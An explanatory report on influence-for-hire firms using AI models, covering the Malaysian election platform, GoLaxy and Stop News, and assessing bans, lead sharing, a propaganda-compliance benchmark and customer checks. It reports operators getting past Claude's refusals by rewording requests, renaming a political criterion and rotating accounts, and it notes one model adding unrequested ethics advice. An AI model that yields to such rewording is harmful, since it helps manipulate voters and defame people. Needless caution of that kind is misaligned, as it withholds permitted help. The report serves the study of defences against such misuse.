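The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, at least a couple of hundred per persona. Engagement could be as little as liking a stranger's post, which the stranger may not have noticed. No post went viral, but the operators seem not to have wanted that. They mostly had the personas express moderate views over a long period.

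### BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned an account whose user had used Claude to build and run an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic reports "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, which it says sold access to the platform. The seller's documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

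The people behind the platform presented it to outsiders as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. The disguise is convenient because a company that really fights disinformation also has to collect posts, map networks of accounts and follow political quarrels. Predictvia, the Florida company that Meta caught in 2023, had advertised itself in much the same way.

The platform's targeting system covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The user loaded census data, electoral data and millions of voter records, and Claude helped build software that profiled voters in each constituency. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. Anthropic does not explain how the user obtained the voter records.

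The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X to distribute content. Its software "warmed up" each account by making it behave like a real user's before the operators used it for political purposes. The software also regularly replaced each account's IP address and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. The user built dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to track the likes and views the fake accounts generated for each target. A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views a target should receive.

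Anthropic saw one request for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. If the views came only from the platform's own accounts, each account would have had to load Anwar's posts about a thousand times. For another senior official, the dashboard showed view counts in the millions. Anthropic could not verify these figures because they came from the seller's tools, and a firm that sells views has a reason to display large numbers. Even if the figures were accurate, they would mostly reflect visits by the software, not by Malaysian readers.

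The fake accounts were also poorly suited to targeting by constituency. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts would come to four or five per constituency, and posts on X can be seen outside the constituency they are meant for. It is unclear how the accounts could have used such detailed profiles. The profiles might have been more useful for advertising or canvassing, or just to impress a buyer.

The platform also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain was registered on May 10, 2026. Software copied articles from real Malaysian outlets, Claude rewrote them several times, and the site published them under invented bylines. The site also republished material from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing any sign of its origin. This may have been a service to another client, or just a cheap way to fill the site. A linked YouTube channel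 had a single video.

Finally, the user had Claude work on dossiers, styled as intelligence reports, that accused an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations of wrongdoing. Anthropic says the operators invented all the allegations. When Claude researched the people named, it found nothing to support the claims.

Claude refused, or partly refused, several times. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same capability. Anthropic does not publish the exchanges, so readers cannot tell how much the refusals delayed the user or reduced the quality of the work. The same thing happened in an unrelated case in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator had Claude score a radio station's staff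 partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criterion, the operator gave it a neutral name and continued.

Rewording probably works even better for software than for dossiers, which have to contain the accusation. A program that rotates IP addresses and schedules activity for a thousand accounts need not mention Malaysia or politics, and a programmer could describe it as a tool for testing websites.

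Anthropic found the account through its own detection systems and rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, the same as LKM's.

The published evidence that the product existed is stronger than the evidence that anyone bought it. Anthropic names no buyer and describes no contract or payment. The requested views favoured Anwar and the dossiers attacked an opposition politician, so someone on the government's side might have been paying. But the same user was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, and a firm hoping for government work might have boosted the prime minister without being asked, as a demonstration. 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the Malaysian government had ordered the operation.

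Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt to win the contract succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) describes the attempt as unsuccessful, which is a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's.

### The replies from Turkey and Malaysia

The Turkish company named in the press rejected the accusation. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports its explanation that the names are merely similar. 12punto identifies the company that issued the denial as BBS Teknoloji, whereas Anthropic named BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Anthropic may have meant a different company from the one that answered, or it may have linked the platform to the wrong firm. Its report lists the platform's domains, servers and accounts but does not set out the evidence connecting them to BBS, so for now outsiders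 have to take the attribution largely on trust.

In Malaysia, politicians were the first to react publicly. The youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and its coalition, Barisan Nasional, asked for a joint investigation and stronger laws against using AI to manipulate elections. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) also reported that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the national regulator, would review the matter and seek clarification.

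Two months later, in mid-November, the communications ministry told parliament in a written answer that the commission was still asking Anthropic for more information and would then decide what to do. The ministry added that the government was drafting a bill on AI, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), a Danish version of a report by the news agency AFP.

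On November 23 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the investigation had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied. Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an opposition member, pointed out that Teo had given the same answer on November 11. Teo responded, "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments" (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

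Anthropic probably holds the most useful evidence, including the account's payment details and the full conversations. It said in its September report that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but did not say whether Malaysia received any. The commission also has its own leads. Anthropic published a list of the platform's domains, server addresses and fake accounts, which an investigator could take to X and the hosting companies. The millions of voter records may have come from a source in Malaysia. If the seller approached the commission, which is the national communications regulator, for a contract, the correspondence may be in the commission's files. That possible contact makes the commission an awkward choice to lead the inquiry, though there is no sign that it did anything wrong.

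### GoLaxy

What outsiders know about GoLaxy's influence work comes mostly from leaked documents. No model provider caught the firm through its own monitoring. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Mandarin in April 2025. Vanderbilt announced the find that August and began releasing the nearly 400 pages in stages (Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025)). The source seems to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

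GoLaxy, based in Beijing, began by monitoring public opinion for Chinese officials. The German Marshall Fund found an archived page from 2009 on which the company advertised a monitoring system and cited the previous year's tainted milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis that officials would want to contain. Demand for such systems rose after 2016, when the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Even small cities with little international exposure now want suppliers to monitor Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts.

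The product described in the leaked documents does more than monitor people. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) explains that GoLaxy uses social media data to build profiles of particular people, then engages and manipulates them through AI personas that adapt to the target. GoLaxy calls its distribution software the Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro". Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said the documents showed a new generation of Chinese information operations.

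Accounts of the documents identify DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models as open weights, as the AI supplier. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek with GoPro to create fake profiles, map networks and push narratives favourable to Beijing. The German Marshall Fund more cautiously reports GoLaxy's claim that DeepSeek's technology made the firm's public opinion *monitoring* more effective, which is a different task from running personas. It also describes companies in the industry building DeepSeek's R1 model directly into their products or basing their own models on it.

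The dates are another reason for caution. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and released R1, its best-known model, in January 2025. Much of the dated material must therefore describe plans or work that did not involve R1.

GoLaxy's claim to work for security and military bodies is easy to believe. It has publicly listed them among its clients, and it began removing references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. But this doesn't establish what the military bought, and a contractor can exaggerate as much in its internal papers as in its brochures. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the firm.

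The evidence that GoLaxy has used its system on the public is weaker. The Vanderbilt researchers concluded from the documents that GoLaxy had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. Researchers who looked at the fake accounts listed in the files found that they were at an early stage of development and apparently not yet involved in sophisticated campaigns. The German Marshall Fund concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing, at GoLaxy and across the industry. Most products still depend on people. One rival's software, Army Dog, assigns tasks and talking points to human commenters and tracks what they post.

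GoLaxy wanted to sell AI personas and had begun preparing accounts for them. Nobody has shown publicly that the personas worked, or that a model ran them on a large scale. If they did work, a Chinese firm would gain a lot, because few employees in this industry can write convincing English or most other foreign languages, and a model removes much of that shortage. If GoLaxy runs DeepSeek's models on its own machines, no provider can ban the firm from using them.

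### What a ban stops

LKM needed Claude for every article, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped new articles, at least until LKM found another model. But once Claude has written the code for a dashboard, the code runs on the firm's own servers without contacting Anthropic. Anthropic's published technical details about the Malaysian platform include code repositories and server addresses, so at least some of the software was already outside Anthropic's control.

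Most products of this kind combine software that is finished with functions that need a model every day:

| Part of the product | What Claude did | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Personas in the 2025 case | Chose their likes, shares and comments, and wrote the comments | Activity stops until the firm connects another model |
| Voter profiles for Malaysia | Helped build the targeting system | Finished profiles remain usable |
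| Fake X accounts for Malaysia | Wrote software to warm up and manage them | The software keeps running |
| Malaysia Pulse | Rewrote articles | New rewrites stop until the firm connects another model |
| Dossiers | Drafted and revised the text | Finished dossiers remain usable |

The entries in the last column are inferences. Anthropic has not said whether the fake accounts stopped posting after the ban, and it acknowledges that it cannot see an operation after it goes live.

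Even the functions that need a model may stop working only briefly. A programmer can often switch a program from one model to another by changing a few lines of code. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives an example from outside the influence trade. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a surveillance platform for the government of Mali, which then ran the platform locally on other models.

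A ban can still hurt a firm that has finished its software, but more slowly. Programs that control fake accounts have to imitate normal visitors to X, and they can break whenever X changes its website or detection methods. The firm then needs a programmer or another coding model to repair them. A ban does much more damage when the platform is half-built, since it may be worth nothing to a client. With a platform like the Malaysian one, most of the benefit of a ban depends on catching the firm before the software works, whereas a ban at any time would have prevented LKM's remaining articles.

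After that, the companies whose services the software uses can do the most. X can close the thousand accounts and a hosting company can take Malaysia Pulse offline, and neither needs to know which model wrote the code to do so.

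## The case for leaving enforcement to AI providers

AI providers argue that they can often act against an influence operation sooner than hosting companies or social media sites such as X can. A social media site usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says it may see one on Claude "while the operation is still being built", because customers use the model to plan campaigns, choose targets and write the material.

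OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) makes a similar argument. The people OpenAI caught had mostly used its models after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts, but before publishing their posts. AI companies therefore sit between "upstream" businesses, such as email services, and "downstream" ones, such as social platforms, and can notice things that neither would. For example, an email service might see someone open forty addresses and X might see forty accounts agreeing with each other, while the AI provider may see the instruction to invent the forty people behind them.

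Providers can also act quickly and across borders. OpenAI cut off some of STOIC's comments about India less than a day after they began, without a court order. When Anthropic linked an account that was manipulating Malaysian politics to a company in Istanbul, it could ban the account whether or not Turkey or Malaysia had a law against the activity. Providers also hold some of the best evidence of intent, because firms paste office paperwork into their prompts. If a government did the enforcement instead, its officials would need a way to get the same evidence in time.

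### From the policy to the ban

Enforcement starts with a usage policy, which lists what a customer agrees not to do. Anthropic's policy forbids profiling activists and journalists, as well as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for networks of fake accounts that act together. Providers also refuse to serve some countries, and that rule is much easier to apply. OpenAI has to investigate to show that a customer in St Petersburg runs fake newspapers, but it can close the account just because the customer is in Russia.

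The model is the first barrier, since developers train it to refuse some requests. But a refusal blocks only one answer and leaves the account open, so the user can try again in different words.

Providers also use automated systems to look for signs of misuse across a customer's activity. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this proactive detection as one of two pillars, alongside reports from users. Providers have good reason to keep the signals secret, but published cases suggest what some of them might be. One man in Bangladesh connected Claude to a program named "fake_news_3.py", which always asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic calls such a regular pattern a behavioural signature. Its systems can look for the same signature on a new account, even if the name and payment card are different.

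Human investigators then have to work out what the activity is for. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its AI tools had cut some analysis steps from days to minutes, but that investigations still needed human judgment throughout. The conversation alone may not show whether a batch of political tweets is meant for fake accounts, so investigators search for the text online. Once the text has left Claude, Anthropic relies on open-source research, data from other companies and press reports.

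If the investigators are satisfied, the provider bans the accounts, adds what it learned to its detection systems and shares indicators with other companies. Indicators are traces that someone else can search for, such as web domains, account names and server addresses.

### How early the bans come

The best published example of early detection is a case Anthropic classifies as surveillance. In June 2026 it banned an account using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts, with posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic found the project at the pilot stage and does not think anyone had used the accounts yet.

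Anthropic's record looks less impressive in the nine cases it classes as influence operations. In all of them, some material had apparently reached the public before Anthropic finished investigating. Anthropic rated one operation Category One on the Breakout Scale, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, which fed Russian state media. The Category Four operation, run by a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, was on the radio every day. Anthropic learned of it from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project.

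Published cases may make the providers look slower than they are. If a provider bans an account before the user has posted anything, investigators have no website to trace and little to write about. Providers may have banned many accounts this early, but they have not shown that they did.

A provider sometimes sees only a small part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* disclosed a Russian campaign behind a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content. Local employees, who apparently did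 not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what the centre published (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). An influence-for-hire firm that paid local writers and used the model only for paperwork would be just as hard to catch early.

### How often models refuse

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models from eight providers would help spread state propaganda. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran. It selects claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them, drops any that a fact-checking model labels true, and samples 50 of the rest each week.

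The researchers then use four prompts to ask each model to promote each claim. The simplest requests a social media post. The most manipulative casts the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner, as an operator who expected a refusal might. No prompt mentions where the claim came from or whether it is true. A separate model judges the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, and a model's integrity score is the share of its answers that do neither. The judge agreed with human reviewers 92.3% of the time.

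In the July 2026 results, integrity ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores varied more by provider than by model size. Mistral's three models made the claim worse in over 60% of their answers, often by inventing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but in just over half of them it softened the claim or otherwise avoided passing it on. The direct request got more compliance than any of the manipulative framings.

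A model could also get a high score by avoiding politics altogether. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues tried 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and 50 well-documented statements critical of China. These are some of the compliance rates, in per cent:

| Model | State-backed claims | Benign claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 | 70 | 55 |
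| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66 | 91 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku's high integrity score comes partly from general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as softening the claim. Kimi K3 separates propaganda from harmless facts as well as any model in the test, but it also avoids true statements that embarrass the Chinese government. Moonshot, its Chinese developer, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer.

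These scores probably overstate how often a model would refuse an influence-for-hire firm, because the researchers chose harmful claims from state-linked sources. LKM wanted news articles rewritten to a fixed length with links, and the Kenyan marketer wanted tweets praising a minister over electricity prices. Such requests are more like the sentence about the Olympics than a conspiracy theory about bioweapons, so the column for benign claims is probably the better guide to how models would treat them. A provider could train its models to refuse such work too, but then ordinary campaigns, charities and newsrooms would lose the service.

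The test also has no second round in which the user rewords a rejected request, as the operator of the Malaysian platform did. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. LKM published in about 20 languages.

InfoOps Bench does not measure whether a provider would notice one customer sending the same template thousands of times. Against a marketing firm, such detection matters more than whether the model refuses to write a single article.

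A model's refusal to help with an influence campaign may do little to stop it. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports described thousands of fake accounts, hundreds of staff and the use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. Because the user kept coming back, OpenAI still learned a great deal about the wider effort.

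### Stop News

Bans are supposed to get rid of the customer, which refusals cannot do. OpenAI has twice banned the operation it calls Stop News, which came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company, though OpenAI does not name one.

The first case began with indicators in Meta's threat report for the second quarter of 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) describes how investigators used them to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing comments for X, as well as English and French articles for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Some of the content attacked Ukraine, or France's handling of the Paris Olympics, but one of the British sites seemed to carry no politics. The operation made unusually heavy use of AI images, often bright cartoons meant to catch the eye. The same accounts also wrote Russian copy for businesses around St Petersburg,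 including a renovation company's welcome page and "official" replies to customer reviews.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with platforms and authorities. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the operation had returned to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had banned it again.

The operation now made few images with OpenAI's models. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. Video had become more important. The operators would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT, ask for a news script, have it translated into French, and then request a description and hashtags to help people find the video. In the most elaborate cases, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for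 each, apparently to use in another company's model. Some of the videos had an AI-generated newsreader, which OpenAI does not think its models made. The newsreader was on TikTok by January 2025, about three months after OpenAI published its first report.

The operation's audience does not seem to have shrunk. In 2024 most of its X accounts had fewer than a hundred followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers across Facebook and Instagram. In 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, but the newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 each, and 50 YouTube videos had a total of about 255,000 views. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them in the media, and some of the views may not have come from real people.

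OpenAI lowered the operation's rating from Category Three to Category Two for reasons unrelated to the bans. The original rating relied on "information partnerships" that a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and other organisations seemed to have announced on their websites. Viginum and other researchers later found that the operators had probably invented the partnerships and exploited flaws in the websites to add the announcements.

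Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, an AFP story in a Ugandan newspaper, reports that Viginum thought the operation's websites had been inactive since December, apparently December 2024. But OpenAI says the returning users posted to websites under the same brands. The sites may have been inactive only for a while, or the two investigations may have looked at different sites. Meta's removals and the publicity could explain any pause just as well as OpenAI's ban.

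So the ban apparently made the firm change its product and use more suppliers, but it did not put the firm out of business. Even a short interruption can be useful just before an election, when a client can't wait for the firm to resume work. In June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, OpenAI blocked an operation it called A2Z, which mostly posted about Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on European politics. The social media accounts OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France.

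Bans work least well against customers who expect them. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection, and Anthropic expects him to try again. OpenAI saw what looked like the same behaviour from the Comm&Sense user after banning them.

### Passing leads between companies

A customer banned by one provider can take the same prompts to a competitor. Sharing leads among companies is meant to prevent this, and the clearest example of two AI providers doing so is the Kenyan case, which Anthropic calls GTG-54004.

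The user gave Claude prepared topics, talking points and hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Claude turned them into tweets, counting the characters, and in several sessions it packaged a batch for the user to copy all at once. The tweets about the opposition targeted former president Uhuru Kenyatta and former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) also reported. Anthropic concluded that the model's main value to the user was volume and an authentic tone, since the user had already chosen the political messages.

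After OpenAI tipped it off about a returning user, Anthropic searched for coordinated activity about Kenya, found the account and removed it. Anthropic's own systems had apparently not flagged the user before the tip, so without it the account might have stayed open much longer.

The case also shows that a tip may achieve little. Anthropic removed one very small operation and never learned who ran it. Neither company has said how long the user was active on Claude before the tip, or whether the same person has since been found elsewhere.

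In several other cases, the lead came from a company that had seen the published material. The Stop News investigation began with Meta's report. A tip from Meta also led OpenAI to a Russian network that was promoting an invented academic, "Dr. Manuel Godsin", in African media, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI used the report to find the operation's ChatGPT accounts and discovered that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. After OpenAI passed that on, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, which nobody had publicly connected to STORM-2035 before.

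These examples weaken the claim that AI providers see operations first. In each one, someone else spotted the operation from the outside, and the provider then added valuable detail about what was happening behind it. OpenAI made a more modest and better supported case for provider enforcement in 2024, when it wrote that AI companies' insights could add to the internet's other defences but not replace them.

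Much of this sharing depends on goodwill, since Anthropic decides when sharing is appropriate. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic led to a ban, but Malaysia's deputy communications minister has said that the regulator's inquiry stalled because Anthropic had not replied.

### Choosing what to publish

The companies that investigate these cases also decide which ones the public hears about. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Counting them therefore cannot show how common influence-for-hire firms are among its customers or which countries most of them come from.

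Providers also have their own interests. In June 2026 OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which covered the Chinese campaign against data centers. OpenAI needs data centers and benefits if people associate opposition to them with foreign propaganda. This interest does not make the finding false, and the operators' own work reports are strong evidence that the campaign was covert. But OpenAI might have been slower to publish a report on a campaign supporting data centers.

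Anthropic's dealings with Kenya raise a similar concern. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Kenyan government agreed to cooperate with Anthropic days after the company published its threat report. There is no sign that the agreement influenced the threat report, which found no evidence of government involvement in the tweets. But Anthropic was investigating political manipulation in Kenya while it was negotiating with the Kenyan government, or shortly before it began to.

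The providers' best answer is that they publish enough for others to check. Anthropic explains how it found each operation and lists many of the domains and accounts. Outside scrutiny worked in the case of Stop News, where Viginum and other researchers found a mistake in OpenAI's rating and OpenAI published a lower one. They could check the rating because the partnerships were on public websites, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what the ChatGPT accounts wrote, or whether investigators left out a prompt that pointed to a different client.

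### Counting the misses

A provider's count of banned accounts leaves out the ones it never notices. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic's July update gave 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. Those totals cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so they are almost useless as evidence about influence firms. The increase could come from more abuse, better detection, more users or a few people opening accounts in bulk.

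The cases that began with outside tips are more informative, because the provider is known to have missed them. Two of Anthropic's nine influence operation cases began this way, and the other seven began with its own detection or investigations. Two out of nine is not a miss rate, because outsiders also miss operations and Anthropic selected the nine cases.

Providers reasonably answer that early detection has value even if it is incomplete, and that each case improves the next search. A provider could let an independent team run mock influence campaigns on its service, with fake clients and no real posting, and then publish how many the provider caught. This would not reproduce everything a real firm does, but it would give the first useful estimate of how much gets through.

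### Appealing a ban

A firm that thinks a provider banned it by mistake must appeal to that same provider. Anthropic tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, which its Safeguards team reviews. No AI Lockout, a campaign against this arrangement, argues that a form followed by silence is no real appeal. It cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when users filed about 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3%.

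A low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that reviewers rarely disagreed with their colleagues. The figures are not enough to tell which, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and many of the rest were probably spammers or people who opened another account instead.

There is a good argument for letting AI providers ban influence firms quickly and on their own authority. If a provider had to wait for a tribunal, a firm could finish its campaign before the ruling, and a detailed explanation of the ban would help the firm avoid detection next time. But the provider could still allow a neutral review after the ban, with the sensitive evidence kept confidential. Such a review would matter most where a provider publicly names a company, because other suppliers and clients may then drop it. The Turkish company that denied any link to the Malaysian platform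 can dispute Anthropic's account in the press or go to court, but it has no independent reviewer to appeal to.

### What other providers disclose

Most of the detailed public cases of influence-for-hire firms using AI models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Quelle and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with the AI threat tracker published by Google's threat intelligence group, as evidence that large AI companies document state-backed misuse of their own models. State-backed misuse is only part of the problem, since a marketing firm may have no connection to a state.

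Meta has exposed influence-for-hire firms for years in its role as the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its threat reports are useful to AI providers because they describe posts and fake accounts. The reports can't cover Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, in the same way, because people can run the models without Meta seeing how they use them. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) lists one network that used uncensored models based on Llama 3 in this way.

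None of the best-known influence-for-hire cases comes from a disclosure by xAI, the developer of Grok, or by the Chinese providers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Quelle and colleagues did not include Grok in their test. Moonshot blocks prompts critical of China, so an inability to screen requests would not explain any lack of enforcement against influence firms.

A provider that publishes no cases may have few influence-for-hire customers, may not look for them, or may ban them without telling anyone. Providers that publish their cases look as if they have the worst problem, and a firm reading those cases learns which providers to avoid.

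## The case for checking who the customer is

After banning STOIC's accounts, OpenAI conceded that it had disrupted the firm's activity but not the firm itself. The same people can return with a new email address and payment card. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a provider to verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. With that information, a provider could turn some customers away at the start and ban companies or people instead of just their accounts.

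### From banks to AI

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where governments introduced them to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual steps. A bank asks for proof of identity, looks more closely at riskier customers, such as those with ties to high-risk countries, and may review past transactions by hand. The paper suggests that AI developers could vet users in a similar way before giving them a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm.

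*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the general argument that a company can trace misuse and cut off whoever is responsible if it ties access to a verified identity, a declared purpose and records that an auditor can read, and that the prospect of being traced and cut off deters people. The paper describes know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a success in finance and their use in AI as a natural extension.

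The comparison with banks suits influence-for-hire firms quite well. Most of what a money launderer does looks like ordinary banking, and a €40,000 transfer looks strange only to someone who knows the customer is a florist. Similarly, a request for a 600-word article about Congolese mining looks ordinary to a provider that doesn't know who the customer is. If the customer has said it writes product descriptions for shops, three hundred such requests are a reason to investigate.

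None of the main proposals was designed with influence firms in mind, though. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover only developers of frontier models. An influence firm doesn't develop models, so it would fall far below the threshold.

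*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out a process for deciding which cybersecurity companies should get powerful hacking tools for defence. The applicant describes its intended use and names the staff who would have access. The developer, or a third party acting for it, then verifies the organisation's legal status, assesses its internal controls and runs background checks on staff. This process makes sense for a tool that can break into a power station, but an honest marketing agency would not go through it to get help with captions. Any version for ordinary customers therefore has to be much lighter.

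The simplest customer check is cheap. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites Stripe Identity, a commercial service whose prices start at $2 per verification, roughly a tenth of the price of a basic monthly chatbot subscription. That pays for software to compare a face with a passport, but a person still has to read a customer's account of its business and decide whether to believe it.

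### Four different checks

People use "KYC" for at least four checks, and a firm that passes one may fail another:

- A legal identity check establishes that a person or company exists and is the one opening the account, using a passport or a company registration number.
- An ownership check establishes who controls the company.
- An intended-use check asks what the customer plans to do with the model.
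- A client check asks on whose behalf the customer is working.

A provider can confirm a customer's identity from official documents and can often confirm its ownership from company registers. To find out how the customer will use the model and who its clients are, the provider has to start with what the customer chooses to tell it. Checking ownership doesn't replace asking about clients. If someone in Kinshasa paid LKM, the French agency with 70 fake news sites, to take the Congolese government's side against Rwanda, that person did not need to own shares in LKM.

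### What providers ask for in December 2026

OpenAI started verifying organisations in April 2025. Verification unlocked its more advanced models and required a government ID, which a person could use for only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the broader current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, its address, a tax or registration number, and accurate information about its activities or intended use, but the rules list no question about its clients. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and screen the business for risk.

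OpenAI asks for verification only before a customer can use certain products, features or models, and a business it does not approve can keep the access it already has. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company asks individual users for identification only "occasionally".

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks "for a few use cases", carried out by an outside company, Persona Identities. A user may see a verification prompt when trying to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks for abuse. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows a photo ID and may have to take a selfie. The page lists no question about what the organisation will do with Claude or whom it works for.

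In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it doesn't offer Claude, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese groups had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. The Decoder reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule could block a front company for a firm like GoLaxy, if Anthropic can discover who owns the front. It doesn't affect a French agency with French owners, because it applies to ownership regardless of what a company sells.

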